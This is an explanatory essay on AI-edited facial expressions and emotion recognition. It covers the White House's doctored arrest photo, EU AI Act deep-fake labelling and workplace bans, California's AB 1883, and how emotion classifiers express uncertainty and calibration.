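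PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) reports the Guardian's observation that the protester's skin also looked darker in the manipulated photo. The White House didn't disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. The picture had no watermark, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that people could detect the change only by comparing the two versions.

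Several other pieces of evidence confirm that she wasn't crying:

- Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest. He told The Intercept, for *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), that she was "calm, rational, and dignified".
- Her husband filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she didn't appear to cry at any point in more than seven minutes of video.
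- The White House didn't dispute the alteration. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, replied that "the memes will continue".

(In the husband's video, an agent who is filming the arrest assures her that the footage won't appear on Twitter, and adds: "We don't want to create a false narrative.")

It is much less certain which software made the change. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to pictures made with its AI tools, and tells people to ask its chatbot, Gemini, whether a picture contains one. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the picture this way. At first Gemini replied that someone had probably made or modified it with Google's AI. Hours later it called the picture an authentic photograph and described the weeping woman as stoic. On the third attempt it replied that Google's AI hadn't made the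 picture, and that it couldn't tell whether another company's had. Google couldn't explain the discrepancy. The journalists had no other way to check for the watermark, so they couldn't tell whether the first answer was wrong or the later ones had missed it.

The edited photograph is clear evidence against the picture editor's defence. Even someone who thinks that tears reveal nothing about a person's feelings would have concluded from it that Levy Armstrong wept in custody, which is false. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that the picture makes her look "weak and scared", and that some people may interpret this as guilt. Those viewers would be inferring a feeling from an invented expression, and then guilt from the feeling. Lichtman thought the post could conceivably prejudice her case. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that a judge would dismiss the charges or impose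 any meaningful sanction because of it.

The White House defended the picture as a meme. Huamani (2026) reports in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* that David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell University, thinks this was an attempt to present it as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, said that people who are always online would instantly recognise it as a meme, while "your grandparents" might not, because it looks real. He thus largely conceded that the picture could mislead many older voters.

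Edits also weaken the evidence from unedited photographs. In the applicant example, if editors added a scowl to 10% of the pictures, regardless of what the applicants felt, and viewers couldn't tell which ones, 37% of angry applicants and 14.5% of the others would appear to scowl. The probability that a scowling applicant is angry would fall from 40% to 22%. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that the White House's post was eroding the trust people should have in information from the government.

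Newsrooms mostly avoid deciding what an expression means by forbidding edits to it. The Associated Press has long barred its staff from digitally adding anything to a news photograph or removing anything from it. An editor applying such a rule can reject added tears because they weren't in the original photograph, without needing a theory of emotion.

### What EU law requires

The EU has a broader rule, in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its paragraphs matter for edited faces:

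- Article 50(2) covers providers, meaning companies that offer AI systems. They must mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can detect.
- Article 50(4) covers deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must tell viewers when a picture, video or recording is a deep fake.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

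In July the European Commission published its interpretation of the article in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the Commission, a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. This seems wise after the SynthID episode. Content can also be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive.

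The White House made its post before the rules applied, and they aren't retroactive. If it posted a similar picture now, the guidelines suggest that Article 50(4) would apply, since they count deployers outside the EU who post deep fakes on the open internet as covered. Calling the picture a meme probably wouldn't qualify it for the lighter disclosure rule for satire, which applies only if viewers can plainly see that the content is satire. The European Commission excludes ambiguous content. Even if the post broke the rules, a national regulator seems very unlikely to collect a fine.

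The Act applies only if AI made the change. Article 50 would not require a label if someone had painted the tears by hand, although viewers would draw the same conclusions about Levy Armstrong.

### A group photo in which everyone smiles

Most edited expressions are much friendlier than this. Best Take, a feature on Google's Pixel phones, analyses the expressions in a series of group photographs and can replace one person's face with a better version from another shot. The result may show six people smiling together who never all smiled at once.

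Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, used this feature to argue that the AI Act's definitions were too vague. They thought an average viewer would probably still consider the photograph authentic, because the person did smile within seconds of the rest of the picture being taken. But the feature's time frame is ten seconds, long enough for a mood to change. Their example is a person who stops smiling while everyone else laughs at a joke at that person's expense.

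Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing", and Meding and Sorge were unsure whether Best Take qualified. Phones have long combined several shots to make panoramas, or to capture bright and dark areas in one picture, and people regard this as normal. But Google markets Best Take as something special, and the feature alters particular faces because of their expressions. Meding and Sorge concluded that it could produce deep fakes that fall outside the exemption.

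The European Commission's guidelines partly answer this, although they don't mention Best Take. They describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, such as by minor cropping, reducing noise or removing red eyes. They require a mark for composite images that change how people or events are represented, a description that fits a photograph of a shared laugh that never happened fairly well. But they exempt minor cosmetic changes, and opening the eyes of someone who blinked looks like one. Google may therefore have to mark only some Best Take photographs, though marking all of them would be simpler.

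The family that took the photograph doesn't have to label it, even if they post it on social media, because Article 50(4) doesn't apply to purely personal use. That seems right for most group photographs, because viewers know that people smile for the camera, and it usually matters little whether a particular guest enjoyed the wedding.

The same picture could matter a great deal if an employer used it as evidence that a woman had enjoyed an office party at which, she says, a colleague harassed her. Meding and Sorge cite the use of photographs in court as a reason not to interpret the transparency rules too narrowly. A smile from Best Take would still be better evidence than one from an image generator, because she did smile at about that time.

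### A frown turned into a smile

It is unclear whether the provider of an editing program must mark a picture in which the program turns an applicant's frown into a smile. The European Commission includes "face replacement or substantial facial modification" in its examples of changes that need a mark, but doesn't explain when a modification becomes substantial. It says only that an edit goes beyond the standard kind if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

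In its explanation of deep fakes, the Commission also treats someone's "personal characteristics or expressions, such as image, voice, behaviour, performances" as part of that person. It uses "expressions" broadly and doesn't mention smiles, but a facial expression still seems to fit because it is part of someone's image and behaviour.

It would be wrong to measure the change by the number of pixels it affects, as Meding and Sorge showed.

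 The Act also exempts systems that don't "substantially alter the input data", and one common way to measure an alteration is the root mean squared difference between two pictures:

d = √(average of (old value − new value)² over all the pixels)

If the applicant's mouth and brows fill 1% of the frame and the edit changes the colour values there by 20 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, then d = √(0.01 × 20²) = 2. Brightening the whole picture by two steps, which hardly anyone would notice, gives the same result. Meding and Sorge demonstrated the problem by adding a pistol to one copy of a photograph and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in another. Both copies differed from the original by 1.83. They wanted legislators to delete the exemption for small changes to the data, because the Act already exempts changes that don't affect the meaning.

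The legislators kept it, but the European Commission treats an alteration as substantial if it significantly changes either the data or the meaning. If the courts agree, a provider can't avoid marking a new smile by arguing that the edit changed only a few pixels. This answers Meding and Sorge's objection about pixels fairly well, but it only partly answers their objection about vagueness, since the Commission leaves the decision to a "case-specific assessment".

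Turning a frown into a smile should count as an edit that must be marked, because it changes what most people would take the picture to mean. Providers could check this without knowing what the person pictured felt, by showing the original to one group of people and the edited version to another, and asking both to describe the person in their own words. If the first group writes "annoyed" and the second writes "pleased", the meaning has changed.

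Subtler edits are harder to identify. When the software increased a partner's smile on the video dates, people didn't report significantly more smiling, but they did think the partner liked them more. A provider who asked viewers only to describe the face might find no difference and leave such an edit unmarked. It would be better to also ask viewers what they think of the person.

### An actor's performance

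Studios can now change an actor's expression after filming, for example by transferring movements from another performance. This is unlikely to mislead cinema audiences about the character, since the film determines what she feels, but it may mislead them about the actor. A critic could praise an actor for a restrained half-smile, or a casting director could find it wooden, when it was created in editing.

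Editing software may also make performances more conventional, since professional actors often portray anger without a scowl. An editor who types "make him angrier" into a program trained on labelled faces may well get the scowl that the actor decided against.

The European Commission expects de-ageing, replicas of dead actors and simulated performances, "including parts thereof", to make a film a deep fake in many cases. It doesn't expect special effects, AI-generated backgrounds or ordinary post-production to do so. A new smile on a real actor is arguably a simulated part of a performance, which the studio would then have to disclose. For evidently fictional works, it can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The same edit is more serious in a documentary, because viewers take the face as evidence about a real person. The Commission mentions untruthful depictions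 of people in documentaries as a separate concern.

Labelling an edited expression for the audience does little for the actor, who may care more about being asked. The 2023 contract between the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the studios required a performer's consent for digital alterations, unless the performance remained substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. This exception leaves room for argument over a single expression. If the script has "she smiles" and the actor frowned, a studio could claim that changing the frown to a smile brought the performance closer to the script.

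### An advertisement

Viewers know that advertisers pay models to look pleased, so widening a model's smile in a yoghurt advertisement probably misleads few people about how she feels. The wider smile might still make viewers like her more, as the edited smiles did on the video dates, and advertisers would presumably want that.

Testimonials are different because viewers take a customer's reaction as evidence that the product is good. If a company films a real customer tasting its yoghurt and edits her blank face into a smile, viewers would be wrong about what her face did, and probably about whether she liked the yoghurt.

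The European Commission makes a similar distinction for products. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't a deep fake as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car, but an AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is can be one. The Commission doesn't discuss an edited smile on a real customer. By the same reasoning, such an edit should need a visible label, since it affects what viewers believe about the product. The lighter rule for creative works probably wouldn't apply, because the Commission says it doesn't cover a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product.

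The duty to label falls on whoever decides how to use the AI. If a yoghurt company hires an agency and leaves it to decide whether and how to use AI, the company isn't a deployer under the guidelines, so the agency has to add the label.

It is uncertain how much a label would help. The experiment can't show whether a warning would have cancelled the edits' effect, because nobody on the video dates knew about the edits until afterwards. An agency could test this by showing the same edited customer to two groups, only one of them with the label, and asking both how much she liked the yoghurt.

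## Laws that restrict emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, which requires labels on some edited faces, also restricts software that infers emotions from real ones. An employer in Paris would break the law by using such software to judge whether a job applicant was angry. An employer in Los Angeles who did the same probably wouldn't break California's new law, which protects existing employees. Neither law stops the police from using the software on a suspect.

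### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a program identifies an emotion when it matches a face or voice to an emotion that somebody has programmed in, and infers one when it has learned from data how to detect it. The definition would therefore cover both a program that looks up lowered brows in a table of emotions and a neural network trained to detect emotions.

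Recital 18 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, gives 11 examples of emotions, including anger, shame and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep isn't an emotion recognition system.

Biometric data here means processed data about someone's body or behaviour, such as a facial image or a voice, but not what they write. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a series of essays by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Commission therefore leaves emotions inferred from text outside the Act's ban. The ban doesn't stop an employer from running its staff's emails through a program that scores their mood.

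The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if it allows someone to identify a particular person. Emotion recognition software seldom needs to identify people, so a court that applied the GDPR's definition could exempt most of it from the AI Act's ban. The Commission uses the Act's own, wider definition. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission has disregarded recital 14, under which courts should interpret "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR. The wider definition fits the purpose of the ban better, but the courts could still choose the narrower one.

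### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't mention job applicants, but the Commission treats hiring as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. It would be odd to protect people from their first day in a job but not during the interview, when they have even less power to object.

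The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer who collects data under either exception can't use it for anything else.

The Future of Privacy Forum identifies several cases that the ban may miss:

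- A program may infer emotions as a sideline. It is unclear whether the ban covers software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also report the participants' moods.
- A shop may look for emotions in its customers, which the ban allows as long as the shop doesn't track its staff. (A camera over the till will have trouble avoiding the cashier.)
- The definition in Article 3(39) includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. An employer might use video calls to predict which employees are about to resign.

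The Dutch authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. The Commission's example, a system that infers that a student is "furious and about to become violent", does little to settle the question because it includes both an emotion and an intention. On a literal reading, a program that first detects unhappiness and then predicts a resignation is illegal, while one that learns to predict resignations directly from faces may not be. The second program would be no better for the employee, and it would be harder for her to challenge because it gives no reason she could dispute.

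### A smile, an attitude and a smartwatch

Under recital 18, detecting a "readily apparent" expression, such as a frown or a smile, is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The European Commission gives the example of a television company that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The legislators were roughly right to separate the claim "this is a smile" from the claim "she is happy".

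The distinction between counting smiles and inferring emotion is harder to apply once somebody uses the count. If the software adds the label "happiness", the television company has broken the law. If it reports "14 smiles" and a manager concludes that the newsreader is happy, the manager has made the inference, and it isn't obvious whether the company has used the software to infer emotion. If the company sacks her for smiling only 14 times, it has inferred no emotion, so this ban doesn't protect her.

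A seller might also claim that its score describes only how a face looks to other people, for example that most observers would call the person angry. The Commission's draft rejects a similar argument by treating software that finds a person "showing, for example, an angry attitude" as emotion recognition, and it warns against getting around the Act by referring to attitudes. A regulator who followed this reasoning would probably treat "appears angry" the same way. That seems right for a job interview, because an employer would act on either label. But a seller who honestly describes a score as perceived emotion would then have no legal advantage over one who promises to read feelings.

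The draft is less consistent about posture. It counts a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition, because the software judges whether somebody is angry and likely to fight. But its list of police tools that generally aren't high-risk includes software that detects running, raised arms or "a fighting stance". The Commission would presumably distinguish between detecting a movement and interpreting it, but both programs might analyse the same video in the same way and differ only in the label they show the officer.

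The exclusion of pain and fatigue is also hard to apply. Researchers have proposed lowered brows as part of the facial expressions of both pain and anger, so a company could sell nearly the same program as a detector of either one. A regulator would have to look at what customers use it for.

The draft also covers a smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that she is sad, curious or bored, even if nobody else sees the result. The watch meets the definition because it infers emotions from biometric data, but the reasons for the law apply to it much less well. The wearer chose the watch, can take it off, and is best placed to notice when it is wrong. A system that learns about one person and checks its guesses with her is also one of the few that a constructionist might accept.

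These are draft guidelines, and they don't bind the courts. The Commission consulted on them until July 2026 and expects to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

### High-risk status and the duty to inform

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal in the EU but classed as "high-risk". Providers will have to show that a high-risk system works accurately and as intended, and that they have assessed and reduced the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the system uses biometrics, the Commission expects an outside body to assess it as well. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

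The effect of the requirement will depend largely on what the assessors mean by "accurately". If they accept a high score on AffectNet, they will confirm little more than that the software reproduces the judgments of 12 annotators in Denver. The definition refers to people's emotions, so the assessors should ask for evidence about felt emotion, gathered in the kind of place where the customer will use the system. Few sellers could currently supply that evidence.

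Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses emotion recognition professionally to tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it. The European Commission suggests a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's face, or a notice at each entrance to a room where the system is used. The duty covers children, and it applies to recordings analysed later as well as to live video. The notice needn't explain why the system is there, although data protection law may require that separately.

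Until December 2027, the AI Act lets a shop score its customers' faces if it puts up a notice, without first showing that the scores mean anything. The GDPR still applies, and a notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal system legal. But a notice does little to protect people who can't easily go elsewhere, such as a commuter who objects to face scoring at the station but probably still needs the train.

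### Why police and border guards can still use it

The Act has no general ban on emotion recognition by the police. A police force may be able to use it on people it arrests, but can't use it to choose recruits, because recruitment counts as part of the workplace.

The EU's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. EU legislators instead chose a narrower ban and classified most other uses as high-risk.

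They also created separate high-risk categories for "polygraphs and similar tools" used by police and migration authorities. In one example from the European Commission, border guards at an airport interview a traveller while software analyses his answers and behaviour and produces a credibility score. In another, consular staff use a voice analyser in visa interviews. Both tools are high-risk but not banned in themselves.

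The draft considers whether other prohibitions might apply to such tools:

- The Act forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour. The Commission thinks a tool doesn't break this rule merely because it misinterprets stress or cultural differences in expression.
- The Act restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. A lie detector doesn't check a face against a database, so that rule doesn't cover it.
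- The Act forbids some predictions that a person will commit a crime. A program that claims to detect "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may fall under this ban.
- The Act forbids certain kinds of social scoring, which could include ranking migrants' trustworthiness over a period of time.

Only the last two offer travellers much protection, and both depend on the details. The Commission also stresses that a tool's high-risk status doesn't make it legal under other laws, so a national court could still reject it on privacy grounds. It accepts that guards may rely too much on the output even when they make the final decision.

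The police also have a wider exception from the duty to tell people about emotion recognition than from the Act's other transparency rules. They can use it without telling anyone if the ordinary rules on police powers permit it for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, with appropriate safeguards, whereas using a deep fake without a label requires a law that authorises it. A suspect may therefore never learn that a program scored his face, which would leave him unable to challenge the score.

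### The EU's reasons and the scientists' criteria

Recital 44 explains the ban, citing doubts about the scientific basis of these systems. It lists their shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues named the same three in their 2019 review, so the wording probably comes from there, directly or indirectly.

"Limited reliability" fairly summarises the review, which found weak evidence that adults make the predicted faces when they feel the emotions. "Lack of specificity" goes further than the review, which rated specificity "unknown" for most groups. Later evidence supports the recital on this point, at least for actors, who produced about half of their scowls in scenarios that weren't about anger. Generalisability is the most contested of the three. The study of 6 million videos found that facial expressions appear in similar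 contexts around the world, but that doesn't show that they reveal the same feelings.

The recital also applies the criteria more broadly than the scientists did. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces, while the ban covers faces, voices, heartbeats and any other biometric data. A voice may be a better or worse guide to anger than a scowl, and evidence about scowls can't show which.

Weak science alone doesn't explain where the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition. A scowl is no better evidence of anger at a border than in an office, yet the Act bans inferring anger from it only in the office. Recital 44 also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, which could lead to unfair treatment when combined with intrusive software. But a traveller asking to enter a country, or a man in a police cell, usually has less power than a job applicant.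 Legislators could reply that border guards protect the public, while employers mostly protect their profits. That would be a good reason if the software worked, but the same legislators doubt its scientific basis.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final Assembly vote was 56 to 8, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), which reproduces the text. The law sets no starting date, so under California's usual rule it will take effect on 1 January 2027.

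It forbids employers, including public ones, to use a "workplace surveillance tool" with AI to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. Neural data means measurements of the nervous system, such as brain waves. A surveillance tool is almost anything other than a human observer that collects data about employees, including their communications. The law therefore appears to cover software that infers mood from emails, which the EU's ban leaves out.

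The law is narrowest in whom it protects. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", which an applicant isn't yet. Earlier drafts were broader. In May, according to the California Assembly's analysis *AB 1883* (2026), the bill protected "workers", including independent contractors, and counted as an employer anyone who controlled "access to work or job opportunities". Business groups had asked lawmakers to remove contractors, and the final text contains neither phrase. A court would probably conclude that an employer can still score a job applicant's face.

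The exemptions cover companies that develop aircraft or products for defence, national security or space, but only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary.

The law is less clear about safety tools. It doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as allowing any safety tool, including one that infers emotions. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, could reply that the "if" applies to safety tools as well, because otherwise any employer could escape the ban by calling its software a safety measure. The April draft explicitly allowed safety tools only if they didn't use AI to infer emotions, which supports the Commissioner's reading. Lawmakers then rewrote the clause, and each side can cite the change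 as support for its reading.

An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company illegally scores 200 call-centre workers, the maximum could be $500 if the tool counts as one violation, $100,000 if each worker does, and more if each call does. Courts can also order the employer to stop, and the Commissioner or a prosecutor can ask for punitive damages and legal costs.

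Employees can't sue themselves, though. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Commissioner "may" enforce the law, whereas earlier versions required the Commissioner to do so. The Assembly's analysts pointed out in May that the Commissioner's office mainly deals with wages and hours, and that enforcing the bill, then much broader, might cost it millions of dollars. The law also has no equivalent of Article 50(3), so employees may not learn that they have anything to complain about.

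*AB 1883* (2026), an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the practices the bill covers "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". It treats the tools' accuracy as "an open question" and cites none of the research on reading emotion from faces. It quotes an emotion recognition company's advertising to show that such products exist. Its case against the tools is mostly about privacy and control, and would be much the same if the tools worked.

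The two laws give quite different answers to some ordinary cases. The entries for California reflect the text of AB 1883 alone.

| Case | EU AI Act | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| An employer scores an applicant's face for anger | Illegal | Probably legal |
| An employer scores an employee's face for anger | Illegal | Illegal |
| An employer scores the mood of employees' emails | Outside the ban | Apparently illegal |
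| A call centre scores its customers' voices | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Legal |
| A camera detects that a driver is falling asleep | Outside the definition | Unclear, because the law doesn't define "emotional state" |

### Other laws, and enforcement so far

Regulators could act against emotion recognition before the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for breaching the GDPR in its use of AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings of customers and staff. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so it didn't have to decide whether they were biometric. It held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately, because they were in a subordinate position. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this closely resembles the reasoning behind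 the AI Act's ban.

In the United States, most protection for applicants comes from older or narrower state laws, such as the Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests, under which CVS was sued over its video interviews. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain their use of AI to analyse applicants' video interviews and to get consent first, though an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

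US senators introduced two relevant bills on 18 June 2026. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would regulate the data that employers collect about workers, including inferences about their behaviour, and the No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for important decisions, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. LegiScan's *US SB4831* (2026) lists the Stop Spying Bosses Act as still in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

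### Would an accurate system change the argument?

Supporters of a ban usually argue that the science is weak, that the people being scored have little power to refuse, and that feelings are private. To see how much each argument supports a ban, suppose a program were right about people's feelings 99% of the time, in every group and every workplace.

The scientific objection would then mostly disappear, because it applies to current products. A legislator who relied on it alone should prefer a rule that lets sellers offer emotion recognition once they have shown that it works. Part of the objection would remain, because an employer who knew that an applicant was angry still wouldn't know whether she would be difficult to work with.

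The objection about power would get stronger if emotion recognition worked. An employer who could see that an applicant was desperate for the job could offer her less money, while she would learn nothing about how badly the employer needed her. But unequal power can't justify a ban by itself, because employers also have more power than workers when they check sales figures or read references, and few people want to forbid that. A ban on emotion recognition needs a reason specific to feelings.

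Privacy is a reason to restrict emotion recognition even when it is accurate. People decide which feelings to show and to whom, as when a waiter smiles at a customer he dislikes, and an accurate program would take away that freedom. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1883, wrote that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". California's ban on collecting neural data rests on a similar idea, and it applies regardless of how accurately the devices read the brain.

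Managers have always read their employees' faces, but unlike emotion recognition software, they can't watch everybody all day and don't keep a searchable record. An employee can also tell when her manager is looking at her.

Privacy and power together therefore justify restrictions better than either does alone. A person loses privacy when somebody reads her feelings, and her consent doesn't solve the problem at work because her employer has power over her. Only the privacy concern applies to the smartwatch. Its wearer's feelings are just as private, but nobody is making her share them, so there is little reason to forbid the watch.

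Critics say both that the software can't read minds and that it invades them, and the two claims are compatible. An inaccurate program leads to people being treated unfairly because of feelings they don't have, while an accurate one exposes the feelings they do have. Most real programs would do some of each. Supporters of AB 1883 also described software that monitored whether call-centre workers sounded happy enough and reported to supervisors which of them had needed the most prompting. Workers have to sound cheerful for such a program whether or not it can tell when they are faking it.

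The same reasoning applies to the police, because a suspect's feelings are also private and he can't leave. The police can override privacy by searching a house, but they usually have to give a reason and often need a judge's permission. If a system could read emotions accurately, the police might be justified in using it under similar rules. Accuracy wouldn't justify scoring every passer-by, and the system still couldn't tell a guilty person's fear from an innocent person's.

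### The case against bans

A ban can also stop people from using the software for their own benefit. Suppose a blind woman wants her phone to describe her colleagues' faces during meetings. An app that told her "he is annoyed" might well be illegal in her office, because the EU's medical exception covers certified medical devices and a general description app isn't one. This seems harsh, since her sighted colleagues make such guesses all day. The boundary in recital 18 offers a decent solution, since it lets the app tell her that he is frowning and has looked away. She can then draw her own conclusions, as everyone else in the room does. The science also supports little more than descriptions of this kind.

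The case for allowing medical uses is stronger. A therapist might want to track changes in a patient's expressions during treatment, and can check the software against the patient's own account of how he feels. The EU's exception allows this. It excludes stress and burnout monitoring, which could deprive some workers of an early warning they would welcome, but an employer who knows which staff are close to burnout may be tempted to get rid of them. A service that reported only to the worker would remove much of that temptation, though the ban might still cover it.

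In California, business groups argued that the bill was too broad and could affect tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, or that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Some of these worries are easy to answer. Software can detect a shout from its volume without judging whether the person is angry, and lawmakers dropped many of the provisions that the groups disliked most. But the bill could still affect a headband, described in the committee's analysis, that measures miners' brain waves to warn them when they are getting tired. On the stricter reading of the safety clause, an employer couldn't use it, even though a tired miner can cause a fatal accident. The EU handles this better by treating fatigue as a physical state, at least for devices that measure only fatigue.

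The groups also proposed restricting what employers do with the scores instead of banning the tools. A rule against firing someone because of an emotion score would still allow harmless uses, but it would be hard to enforce because a manager who has seen the score can give another reason for the firing. A ban on collecting the scores would block harmless uses too, but an inspector can check whether the software is installed.

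Bans may also prevent anyone from finding out whether the software works. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so universities can still test an "anger" score in real interviews. But companies have little reason to pay for such a study if they can't sell the product afterwards. That matters a good deal if the reason for the ban is weak evidence that the software works, because the ban then discourages research that could provide better evidence. It matters much less if the reason is power and privacy, because a successful study would give employers a better tool for something they shouldn't be doing.

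## Should a model express uncertainty about what a person feels?

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her brother to a general AI assistant and asks, "Is he angry?" Neither the EU's ban nor California's law covers her question, since she isn't his employer, so the assistant's developer has to decide how it should answer. Most people would want it to express any uncertainty, but it could be uncertain about several things, and a percentage can express only some of them.

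### Three kinds of doubt

- The picture may be poor. His face may be blurred, dark or half hidden by a wine bottle, or the photograph may be unlike any that the model learned from. A better picture would help.
- Observers may disagree. Shown a perfect photograph, six people out of ten might call him angry, two sad and two neutral. A better picture wouldn't help, because people see the same face differently.
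- The face may not show what he feels. All ten people might call him angry while he is trying to remember whether he locked the car. Neither a better picture nor more observers would reveal the mistake, but he could.

A confidence score estimates how likely a picture is to carry a given label, so it can fall when the picture is blurred or when annotators disagreed about similar faces. It can't reflect doubt about what the person feels, because if everyone who looked angry in the training pictures had been calm, the labels, the model and its scores would all have been the same.

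A single score also mixes up poor pictures and ambiguous faces. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tried to separate them by training five copies of a network, each from a different random start. They measured doubt as entropy, which is 0 when a network is certain of one label and 1 bit when it splits its probability evenly between two. The entropy of the networks' averaged answer has two parts:

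total doubt = average doubt within each network + disagreement between the networks

Suppose the networks' average prediction is 50% anger and 50% neutral, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If every network predicts 50–50, all of the uncertainty is within the individual predictions, and the expression is probably ambiguous. If half of the networks predict anger with 100% probability and the other half predict neutral with 100% probability, all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement, which suggests that the picture is unlike their training data.

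The separation worked only partly. Uncertainty within the networks had a rank correlation of 0.66 with how much human annotators disagreed about a face, but disagreement between the networks had one of 0.59, so the two measures overlap a lot. Given one clean picture and one badly damaged picture, disagreement between the networks would pick out the damaged one about 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a single network's confidence score. But it did worse than the confidence score when something covered the middle of the face.

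Inoshita and Ueno's program then names the emotion when both measures are low, reports the ambiguity when the networks agree that the face is ambiguous, and passes the picture to a person when the networks disagree. When they set it to reject 70% of damaged pictures, it kept only 18% of the clean but ambiguous faces, though that was nearly twice as many as with a single score.

Even a perfect version would answer "angry", without expressing any uncertainty, for any sharp photograph that all observers read that way. It would therefore give its most confident answer for the brother, even though he is thinking about his car.

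### Calibrated to whose answer?

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level p,

P(the label is right | the model's confidence is p) = p

Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use the standard measure of how far a model falls short of this, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

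ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> ÷ n) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't specify what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model labels 100 faces angry, each with 70% confidence, and a panel of observers calls 70 of the same faces angry. Judged against the panel, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.70| = 0, and the developer can truthfully advertise a perfectly calibrated model. But suppose someone asks the 100 people how they felt, and only 30 say they were angry. Judged against their reports, the ECE is |0.30 − 0.70| = 0.40.

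The Brier score measures this error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an angry person and 0 for anyone else, so lower is better. Saying 70% for all 100 people, 30 of whom are angry, scores 0.30 × 0.3² + 0.70 × 0.7² = 0.37. That is worse than saying 50% for everyone, which requires no model and scores 0.25. Saying 30% scores 0.21.

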